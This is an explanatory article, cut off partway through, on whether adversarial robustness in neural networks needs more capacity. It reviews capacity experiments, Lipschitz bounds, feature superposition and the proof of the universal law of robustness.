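# Does adversarial robustness require larger neural networks, and does superposition explain why?

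## What do robustness, capacity and superposition mean?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the correct answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input, which ordinary classifiers mostly lack. Experiments and theorems since the late 2010s indicate that robust networks have to be larger than ordinary ones, and research on how networks store information has suggested a possible reason, called superposition.

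### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to find the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random changes of a similar size have almost no effect. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified every training image after adversarial changes of about 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The same network made no errors under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Networks are vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which are easy to find by optimisation but rarely occur in random noise.

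An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that makes a model err without changing the correct answer. If someone adds enough ink to a 3 to turn it into an 8, a model that answers "8" is correct, so the altered image is not an adversarial example.

Researchers define a "small" perturbation by fixing a budget, written ε, and a way of measuring length. The ℓ2 length is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any single coordinate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The two budgets permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who shifts each of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An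 attacker with the ℓ2 budget can put the whole 0.5 into one number, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. A claim of robustness therefore holds for one measure of length and one budget. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, note that their theorem uses ℓ2 while the experiments they compare it with use ℓ∞.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. With a budget of zero, it is the same as ordinary accuracy. Checking every perturbation is rarely feasible. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, an exact check is NP-complete for common networks, so the computing time can grow extremely fast with network size. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under all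 of them. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more inputs.

Accuracy under attack is still well below accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public catalogue. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right.

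Nearly all such models come from adversarial training, that is, training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss (its measured error) as far as possible within a stated size. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

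Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and E for the average over the data. Training alternates between the two parts. For the inner maximum, projected gradient descent starts near x, takes several small steps in directions that raise the loss, and moves back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For the outer minimum, an ordinary training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Mądry and colleagues used seven inner steps per image in their CIFAR-10 experiments. So few steps find a bad perturbation but perhaps not the worst one, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, as Brau and colleagues stress, and its success has to be measured by attacking the trained network.

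### The Lipschitz constant

Theorems about robustness often concern a quantity that is easier to handle than robust accuracy. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

L = the largest value of |f(x) − f(z)| / ‖x − z‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs x and z

A small L means a smooth function. Suppose that there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, that the sign of f is the model's answer, and that f(x) = 1 at some input x. Take any z whose distance from x is less than 1/L. Then

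f(z) ≥ f(x) − L·‖x − z‖ > 1 − L·(1/L) = 0,

so f is still positive at z. The same argument with the signs reversed covers points where f is −1. A function equal to ±1 at a point cannot change sign within distance 1/L of it; with L = 10, no perturbation shorter than 0.1 can alter the answer. For several classes Brau and colleagues give the corresponding safe ℓ2 radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. The guarantee is one of stability only, and a model that is wrong at x stays wrong all around it.

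If two training points with opposite labels are a distance D apart, a function that fits both must change by 2 over that distance, so L is at least 2/D.

Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds on L rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not imply that any exist. For example, let f be −1 to the left of −0.01, +1 to the right of 0.01, and a straight ramp in between. The ramp has slope 100, so L = 100 and the guaranteed radius is 0.01. But if all the data are at −1 and +1, the true distance from each point to the nearest change of sign is 1, a hundred times the guaranteed radius. The gap arises because L is the steepest slope anywhere, including where there are no data. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore also covers local versions of L, which depend only on the slope near a given input.

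L is also hard to compute for a large network, so researchers usually bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Szegedy and colleagues obtained bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, which is far too loose to certify anything useful.

L is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a classifier's scores by L gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1 that makes the same decisions and is therefore equally robust. They also trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on images with random labels. This is possible because a classifier only has to order its scores correctly, however small the gaps between them. A bound on L is informative about robustness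 once the outputs have a fixed scale, as they do when f must equal ±1 at the training points. Even then, a theorem showing that L must be large rules out one guarantee of robustness but does not by itself show that adversarial examples exist.

### Three meanings of capacity

Capacity is the size of a model. Researchers measure it in three ways, with no fixed conversion rate between them. The first is the number of parameters, p, which are all the adjustable numbers in the network. The second is width, the number of neurons in a layer. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The third is the number of representation dimensions, which is the length of the vector that holds the network's information at a given stage.

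The simplest case is the two-layer network that Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) studied in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*. With k neurons and inputs of d numbers each, it computes

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x + bₖ),

where ψ is the non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Each neuron has d weights in its vector w, plus one bias b and one output weight a. The total is k(d + 2), or about kd parameters when d is large. With d = 100 and k = 100 the network has 10,200 parameters, a width of 100 and a hidden representation of 100 dimensions.

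Doubling the width of this network doubles its parameters. In a deeper network, doubling the width increases the parameters by a larger factor, because a layer of width w that feeds another of width w has w² weights between them, and doubling both widths quadruples that number. Adding layers raises p without changing the width. In large models, the parameter count is far larger than the width. The language model Llama 3 8B has about eight billion parameters, but the vector that carries information from layer to layer has 4,096 dimensions. A theorem that requires a hundred times more parameters therefore doesn't necessarily require a hundred times more neurons or dimensions.

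### Interpolation

Interpolation means fitting the training labels exactly, or more closely than the true rule could, given the noise in the labels. The noise level, σ², is the average variance of the label given the input. Suppose a labeller marks images +1 or −1 and errs at random one time in ten. The best possible rule then outputs +0.8 or −0.8, and its mean squared error is 0.36, which is σ². A model whose training error is well below 0.36 has memorised some of the labeller's mistakes.

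Interpolation alone generally needs only about as many parameters as there are training points. Each of n training points imposes one equation, f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and Bubeck and Sellke note that n equations generically require only n unknowns. A linear function w·x has d adjustable weights and can fit any labels on up to d points in general position. Each neuron in a two-layer network adds d weights, so about n/d neurons provide n unknowns. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj cite proofs that this many neurons are enough for generic data, meaning randomly placed points with random labels. For example, 10,000 points in 100 dimensions need about 100 neurons, or 10,000 parameters.

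This count leaves out what the function does between the training points. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of dots. When each dot is expanded into a square containing all its permitted ℓ∞ perturbations, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a much more crooked boundary separates the two groups. The drawing makes it plausible that robustness requires more capacity, but doesn't show how much more.

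### Features, superposition and interference

The second set of ideas comes from interpretability research, the attempt to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, here taken as a direction in a layer's activations (the numbers the layer outputs). For example, many models of word meaning have a direction for gender, and adding it to the vector for "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

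A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU at the output. When the features are dense, meaning most are active at once, the network represents the two most important at right angles and discards the other three. When the features are equally important and sparse, each active in about 5% of inputs, the network represents all five, or 2.5 per dimension, along directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

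The price is interference, the spurious change in one feature's readout caused by another feature whose direction is not orthogonal to it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the readout of feature j as

readout of j = aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ),

where a is a feature's activation and v its direction, here of length 1. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a product of 0.31; the remaining pairs are 144° apart and have a product of −0.81. If the first feature alone is active at strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and a small negative bias can remove the 0.31s. Trouble arises when several features are active together, but at a density of 5% that happens in only about one input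 in fifty.

An attacker can choose inputs that would be unlikely to occur by chance. If the attacker changes each feature by 0.1, with signs chosen so that every interference term raises the first readout, that readout rises by 0.1 × (1 + 0.31 + 0.31 + 0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.32, before the ReLU. If the five features had perpendicular directions in five dimensions, the same attack would raise it by 0.1.

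Large networks are likely to pack features in this way. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from a 512-dimensional representation, so the 1,000 readout directions cannot all be perpendicular. It is harder to say how many features such a network represents in total, partly because Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not commit to any.

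### The two questions

The first question is whether robustness requires extra capacity or whether extra capacity merely helps in practice. The best-known argument that it is required is Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness. Under this law, fitting n noisy points in d dimensions with p parameters forces a Lipschitz constant of order at least √(nd/p). For the ten thousand points above, a smooth fit would need about a million parameters instead of ten thousand.

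The second question is whether superposition explains why robustness would require a larger network. Small networks might be fragile because they crowd their features together, and robust networks might need to be larger to spread their features out. The pentagon example, which makes this explanation seem plausible, concerns the number of dimensions in a representation, whereas the universal law concerns the number of parameters and does not involve features.

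## Do small networks fail at adversarial training?

The idea that robustness requires extra capacity came from training experiments. In 2017, four years before the universal law of robustness, Mądry and colleagues reported that very small networks learned nothing useful from strong adversarial training, although they could learn to classify unaltered images well. Later experiments that varied depth, width and shape separately confirmed that larger networks usually end up more robust, but also produced small robust networks that ordinary adversarial training had failed to find.

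### The first capacity experiments

The MNIST experiment started with a tiny classifier that had two convolutional layers followed by an ordinary layer of 64 neurons. Neurons in a convolutional layer come in groups called filters, each of which detects one local pattern across the image. The first convolutional layer had 2 filters and the second had 4. Mądry and colleagues doubled all three numbers four times, to 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 neurons. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

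The CIFAR-10 experiments compared two network sizes, with a budget of 8/255. The smaller was a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The larger had the same depth but ten times as many filters in its main layers, and so roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

They trained each network in three ways: on unaltered images, on images from a single-step attack, and on images from a multi-step attack. The single-step attack, called the fast gradient sign method, computes

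x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x),

which moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss at x. The multi-step attack is projected gradient descent. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | Network | Unaltered images | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
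| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Single-step | Simple | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Single-step | Wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Multi-step | Simple | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Multi-step | Wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Without adversarial training, widening the network made little difference against the multi-step attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), single-step training cut the error rate under the single-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, it gave no protection against the stronger multi-step attack at either network size. The networks had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that the single-step method produces, and scored higher on those images than on unaltered ones.

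With multi-step training, the wide network was 7.9 points more accurate than the simple one on unaltered images but only 2.1 points more accurate under attack. The networks differed much more on the training images, where the average loss under attack was 1.11 for the simple network and 0.0218 for the wide one. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct class. The wide network could fit almost all of the perturbed training images, but most of that improvement did not carry over to new images under attack.

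The MNIST results were more extreme. Mądry and colleagues published them as a plot, but Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained networks with the same layer sizes and reported the numbers in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* After ordinary training, the smallest network classified 98.25% of unaltered test images correctly. After adversarial training, the two smallest networks scored 11.35%, with or without an attack. A network that labels every image "1" would get the same score, because 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s. The next larger network scored 98.15% on unaltered images and 91.38% under attack. Bubeck and Sellke later compared this sudden jump with their law.

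A network that gives every image the same answer is useless, but no perturbation can change that answer. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small network has to give up accuracy on unaltered images to gain any robustness. They reasoned that robustness can require a more complicated decision boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares the decision boundaries of ordinary and adversarially trained networks in the directions along which attacks succeed. In a large 70-layer network, adversarial training increased the variety of nearby classes for six of the ten image categories, and the effect was stronger in a 50-layer network. Six out of ten is weak evidence that adversarial training makes the boundary more complicated, and it doesn't show how many parameters such a boundary would need.

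### Depth and width

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested depth on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers against a 30-step attack, then tested them against a 2,000-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Accuracy under the 2,000-step attack was 42.2% with 152 layers, 43.8% with 200, 44.6% with 338, 46.2% with 518 and 46.7% with 638. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points, compared with only 0.5 points in ordinary training on unaltered images, so depth seems to help more when the task is adversarial.

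Each attack in this study aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class. Such attacks are easier to resist than attacks that succeed by causing any error, so the percentages overstate robust accuracy as it is usually measured. Details of training mattered more than depth. For the 152-layer network, leaving unaltered images out of the training set raised accuracy under attack from 20.9% to 39.2%, about four times the gain from adding 486 layers.

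In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied both the depth and width of wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. They tested all twelve combinations of four depths (28, 34, 40 and 46 layers) and three width factors (10, 15 and 20) against a strong mixture of attacks at 8/255. The number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width, so the largest network has about seven times as many as the smallest.

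Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% for the smallest network to 53.24% for the largest. With 500,000 additional training images, the smallest network reached 58.41% and the largest 61.14%. The extra images raised the smallest network's accuracy by 7.6 points, about three times the gain from the additional parameters.

The shape of the network also mattered. A network with 46 layers and width factor 15 beat one with 28 layers and width factor 20 by 0.96 points, although the two have almost the same number of parameters and take about as long to train. Some increases in size had no visible effect. With 34 layers, raising the width factor from 10 to 15 changed robust accuracy from 51.18% to 51.12%. Ten runs of the smallest network had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point between single networks mean little.

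A weak attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. One of Gowal and colleagues' 70-layer networks, trained with a variant of adversarial training called MART, scored 71.08% under a 20-step attack but 60.63% under the stronger mixture of attacks. Many comparisons of network size rely on 20-step attacks, so small gains in them need confirmation from a stronger attack.

### Width can reduce stability

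An input counts towards robust accuracy if the model classifies the unaltered input correctly and no permitted perturbation changes its answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, measured these two conditions separately. They call the share of inputs that meet the second condition "perturbation stability".

Their training loss has the general form

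loss(x) + λ · (largest loss within the budget around x − loss(x)),

where λ sets the weight on stability. With λ = 1 this is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. For their main experiment they used a variant called TRADES, which replaces the increase in loss with a measure of how much the output changes. They trained 34-layer residual networks with width factors of 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10, ran each setting three times, and tested the networks with a 20-step attack. The accuracy and stability figures below are percentages.

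| Width factor | Unaltered accuracy (λ = 6) | Stability (λ = 6) | Robust accuracy (λ = 6) | Best λ | Robust accuracy (best λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 9 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 12 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 18 | 56.43 |

At λ = 6, the usual setting, wider networks were more accurate but less stable, and the widest network was no more robust than the middle one. The best λ was higher for wider networks, and when Wu and colleagues used the best value for each width, the widest network was the most robust. An experiment that tunes λ on a small network and then reuses it on a large one will therefore underestimate the benefit of size. Even with tuning, increasing the width from 1 to 5 gained 7.6 points, while increasing it from 5 to 10 gained only 0.8.

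To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues analysed very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. They proved that the slope of the loss near an input is at most of order √(mH) for a network with H layers of width m. This upper limit doesn't prove that wider networks have larger slopes, but they also estimated the slopes during training and found that wider networks generally had larger ones.

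This finding is compatible with the claim that robustness requires large networks. A wide network may be capable of a smooth fit and still learn a steeper one if the training loss puts too little weight on stability.

### Where to put the parameters

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether it matters where a network's capacity is. They started with a 34-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. Each stage has twice as many filters per layer as the one before. They varied the number of blocks in each stage independently, using 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and adversarially trained all 125 resulting networks.

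Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust under a 20-step attack than networks with more than 80 million, and robustness varied by up to 6 points among networks with about 20 million. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and about half the parameters of the standard design, which ranked 45th.

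Making the last stage narrower worked equally well. Reducing its width factor from 10 to 4 gave a network with 17 million parameters and a robust accuracy of about 54%, compared with about 52% for the standard design. Removing the whole last stage lowered robust accuracy by 2 points, so the network needed some capacity there. Removing blocks from the first two stages consistently made the network less robust.

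Huang and colleagues then kept the improved proportions and changed the overall width. Robust accuracy under the 20-step attack was 50.90% with 1.07 million parameters, 54.07% with 4.27 million, 54.99% with 17 million, 55.33% with 38 million and 55.35% with 68 million. For a fixed shape, more parameters helped, but almost all of the gain came from increasing the network to 17 million. The 4.27-million-parameter network was more robust than the standard design, which has about ten times as many parameters.

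The new shape's advantage shrinks under stronger attacks but does not disappear. With plain adversarial training, a network in the new shape with 68 million parameters reached 50.03% robust accuracy, while a standard one with 66 million reached 49.18%. With TRADES, the figures were 53.46% and 51.83%. DenseNet-121, a different design, reached 50.34% in the same plain-training comparison with only 7 million parameters.

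Their explanation is that extra capacity helps a network fit perturbed images but also tends to increase its Lipschitz constant. They derived an upper bound on this constant for networks with random weights by multiplying (√h + √h′)·s across layers, where h and h′ are the widths of two neighbouring layers and s is the standard deviation of the weights. Adding width or depth usually increases this product. But like other layer-by-layer bounds, it does not closely match the behaviour of the real network. For instance, narrowing the first stage made that stage smoother but not the whole network. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence than the bound does that the last stage is a bad place for extra capacity.

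The last stage also has most of the parameters. Its layers have 640 filters each, compared with 160 in the first stage, so each has sixteen times as many weights. This is one reason the total parameter count can rise a lot while robustness barely changes.

### More recent comparisons

Some newer studies show how difficult it is to vary network size alone. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) reports tests on fully connected networks with ordinary rather than adversarial training. The tests measured class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest change of class. On MNIST, stability did not always rise with width at first, as it was expected to. Each network trained until it reached 99% accuracy on the training images. Narrow networks took up to seven epochs (passes through the data) and the widest took only two, and longer training by itself increases stability. When every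 network trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width across the whole range.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) instead tries to keep the amount of computation similar across model sizes. Its experiments adversarially train Pythia language models to recognise spam, with 60 rounds of training for the smallest model and 5 for the largest. The attack searches for text that makes the classifier err, so there is no pixel budget and the results aren't comparable with robust accuracy on images. The experiments measure the computation needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%. The paper cites an earlier finding that larger models need fewer adversarial examples but more computation per round. Training against a weaker attack, made of random tokens, did not reach the 10% target at any model size. As with single-step training on images, a bigger model did not compensate for a weak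 training attack.

Broad surveys of existing models provide weaker evidence about the effect of size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the average attack success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But the models also differ in design and training data, and the average includes random perturbations and ordinary image corruptions, which aren't tailored to the model.

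*Concave Certificates* (2026) varies width and depth in a more controlled way, with ten adversarial training runs per setting on 1,000 MNIST images. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply in larger networks, which addresses the concern about overfitting. But the gap can be small at any level of robust accuracy, so this result doesn't show whether small networks are less robust.

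### Small robust networks that training missed

Ye and colleagues showed that the MNIST networks that always answered "1" were large enough for the task. They adversarially trained a larger network while removing whole filters and neurons (pruning) until its layers were as small as those of the networks that had failed. The next table gives robust accuracy on MNIST, in percent, for networks trained at each size from the start and for networks pruned to that size. The second column gives the number of weights going into the large hidden layer, which make up most of the network's parameters.

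| Size | Weights into the hidden layer | Trained directly | Best result from pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,544 | 11.35 | 92.16 |
| 2 | 50,176 | 11.35 | 93.93 |
| 4 | 200,704 | 91.38 | 94.77 |
| 8 | 802,816 | 93.51 | 95.44 |
| 16 | 3,211,264 | 94.65 | – |

At size 1, the pruned network was more robust than a directly trained network with sixteen times as many parameters. It also classified 97.31% of unaltered images correctly. The smallest design could therefore represent a robust classifier, but direct training did not produce one.

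Changing the initial weights did not solve the problem. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing them for the smallest network, each with ten random seeds and several training algorithms. In two of these settings, one run in ten avoided giving the same answer for every input, but those runs ended with much lower accuracy than the pruned network. Copying the initial weights from a larger network failed every time at size 1. They found that training usually got stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat although lower values exist elsewhere. They suggest that larger networks converge more easily because they have more parameters than the data require.

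Pruning helped less on CIFAR-10. The smallest residual network reached 34.40% robust accuracy when trained directly and about 38% when pruned from a larger one, while a network sixteen times wider reached 49.31%. The improvement from pruning shows that part of the gap came from how the small network was trained. The remaining 11 points could reflect a limit on what the small network can represent, or another training method might reduce them.

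Pruning has to take robustness into account to work this way. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, concludes that compression can preserve robustness if it includes a robust training objective, but that naive compression may reduce it. *GRAPE* (2026) instead starts with a small network and gradually adds neurons during adversarial training, with total computation held equal in its comparisons. In both approaches, the final robustness depends on how the network is trained as well as on its final size.

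*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method, points out that deep networks can represent functions that resist adversarial perturbations, but that a training algorithm won't necessarily find one. A successful run proves that a network of that size can reach a certain level of robustness, at least against the attacks used in the test, but a failed run proves very little, because untried parameter values might have worked. Showing that a network is too small requires an argument that covers every possible setting of its parameters.

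## Why does fitting noisy data smoothly take so many parameters?

In 2020, Bubeck and colleagues conjectured a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of all two-layer networks with a given number of neurons, including those that no training algorithm would find. A year later, Bubeck and Sellke proved a more general law that counts parameters instead of neurons. The conjecture and the law apply only to functions that fit noisy training labels, and the proof depends on the noise as much as on the smoothness.

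### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The conjecture concerns "generic" data. The n inputs are independent random points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, unrelated to the inputs, so a network can only memorise them. The conjecture is that, with high probability, every two-layer network with k neurons that fits such data satisfies

L ≥ c·√(n/k),

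where c is a constant that does not depend on n, d or k. Capacity here means width.

A smooth fit is easy to find if the network can be any size. In high dimensions, the directions from the centre of the sphere to two random points on it are almost perpendicular, so the points are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Unless n is enormous, probably no two points are closer than 1. A function that fits the labels then never has to change by more than 2 over a distance of 1, so some function with L = 2 fits them all. The difficulty is expressing such a function with few neurons.

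At one extreme, about n/d neurons are just enough to fit the labels, and the conjectured bound becomes √d. At the other extreme, with about n neurons, the bound is a constant. A smooth fit would therefore need about d times as many neurons as a bare fit. Bubeck and colleagues wrote down a network for the second case:

f(x) = the sum over all training points i of 10·yᵢ·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9)

Each neuron responds only to inputs very close to its own training point. At x = xᵢ the product xᵢ·x is 1, so neuron i contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 times the label. For almost every data set the regions where the neurons respond do not overlap, and L is at most 10 on the sphere.

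They also conjectured that networks of every width between the two extremes can match the bound, but the ones they could build were less smooth. Their construction assigns each neuron a group of n/k training points with the same label, which makes L of order n/k, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of √(n/k). With ten points per neuron, n/k is 10 and √(n/k) is about 3.2.

The lower bound was harder to prove. Their most general result replaces L with an upper bound on L, which is the length of the output weight vector times the largest factor by which the first layer's weights can stretch an input. They showed that for some data sets, this product must be at least of order √(n/k) in networks without biases. But such products can be far larger than L, as they were for AlexNet, so a large product does not imply a large L.

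When n is about as large as d, they proved the conjecture itself with a short argument about dimensions. The k neurons depend on the input only through k weighted sums, which project it onto k dimensions. For random points, this projection keeps on average no more than about k/d of the squared distance between two points. The function still has to change by 2 between points with opposite labels, so its slope must be larger by a factor of about √(d/k). For example, projecting 784 dimensions onto 49 makes the function about four times steeper. The argument holds for any differentiable function of the k projected values, however many parameters it has, so this version is a bound on representation dimensions rather than parameters.

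They also proved the bound for polynomial activation functions of degree q when n is about d^q, the case of the smallest networks that can fit the data.

Their experiments supported the conjectured trend. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on random labels and recorded the steepest slope among 1,000 random inputs. With 100 to 2,000 training points, this slope rose roughly in proportion to √(n/k). In a second experiment with 10,000 points, they varied d from 10 to 5,000. The slope stayed roughly constant in networks with one neuron per point, and grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d neurons. These measurements may understate the maximum slope, because a network can be steeper at inputs that weren't sampled.

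### The universal law

Bubeck and Sellke replaced the two-layer network with any family of functions that p adjustable numbers describe. Their law concerns n independent examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and +1. With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − γ satisfies

L ≥ roughly γ·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level and γ is the amount by which the training error falls below it. For coin-flip labels σ² is 1, and an exact fit gives γ = 1. A constant L then requires p to be of order nd, compared with about n for a bare fit.

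The law has three assumptions. The noise level must be positive. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a moderate number of distributions that each satisfy it. The parameters must be at most polynomial in n and d in magnitude, and a small change in them must cause only a small change in the function.

A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, so the bound becomes √(nd/kd) = √(n/k), as conjectured. The result differs from the conjecture only in its logarithmic factors and its limit on the size of the weights. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed that limit for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor.

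### Isoperimetry and a single smooth function

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function is almost constant on most of the space. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L and average value E f, the exact condition is

probability that |f(x) − E f| ≥ t is at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Gaussian distributions and the uniform distributions on a sphere and a solid cube satisfy it. To see why, consider the height of a random point above the equator of a sphere of radius 1. Height is a function with L = 1 and ranges from −1 to 1, but in 784 dimensions its typical size is only 1/√784, or about 0.036. Almost all of the surface lies close to the equator.

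If all images came from a single isoperimetric distribution, a smooth function would be almost constant over them and could hardly tell cats from dogs. With a mixture, in which cats and dogs each have their own isoperimetric distribution, a smooth function can be near +1 on cats and near −1 on dogs. It is still almost constant within each class, so it cannot easily fit random errors in the labels.

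The proof is simplest for coin-flip labels and an exact fit. If a function f, chosen before seeing the data, has an average of zero or more, it must fall at least 1 below its average to equal −1. By isoperimetry with c = 1, the probability of this is at most 2·exp(−d/(2L²)). If the average is negative, the same bound applies to the label +1. Every smooth function therefore has at least one label that it rarely produces.

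The limit depends strongly on L. In 784 dimensions, it is about three in ten million for L = 5 and about 4% for L = 10. For L = √d = 28, the formula gives a number above 1, so it rules out nothing. This is why √d appears in the conjecture as the Lipschitz constant of the smallest networks that fit the data.

Fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters because a smooth function's value at a random point is rarely far from its average. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022) instead attributes the difficulty to large distances between data points, saying that random points on a sphere are almost all a full diameter apart. The typical distance is 1.41 times the radius, not twice the radius, and larger distances would make a smooth fit easier because the function would have more room to change.

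### From one function to a whole family

Of the n points, only those with the function's difficult label count, because we can assume the function fits all the points with its easy label. About half of the points have the difficult label, but which label is difficult depends on the function. *Paper Analysis* (2023), an online walk-through of the proof, therefore uses the cautious figure of n/13 points for each label. Coin flips almost always produce at least that many of both. The small chance of getting fewer depends only on the labels, so it is counted once rather than once for every function.

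The inputs are independent, so the probabilities for the difficult points multiply. The chance that f fits everything is at most about

exp(−nd/(26L²)),

or exp(−nd/L²) if constants in the exponent are left aside. With 60,000 points in 784 dimensions and L = 5, it is about 10 to the power −30,000.

This calculation holds for a function that someone chose before seeing the data, whereas training chooses a function because it fits the data. The proof deals with this by covering every function that training could return. If the family contains N functions, all with Lipschitz constant at most L, the probability that at least one of them fits the data is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities (a union bound):

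N·exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless log N is at least of order nd/L². Rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/log N), again up to constants. A smoother fit requires a much larger family, so that a few members happen to match the labels.

A network with real-valued parameters can represent infinitely many functions, so the final step is to replace them by a finite grid. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, wrote out this step with explicit constants. Let W be the diameter of the region that contains the parameter vectors, and J the largest ratio of change in the function to change in the parameters. If the grid points are about γ/(16J) apart, every function in the family lies within γ/16 of a function on the grid. The grid has at most

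N = (48WJ/γ)^p

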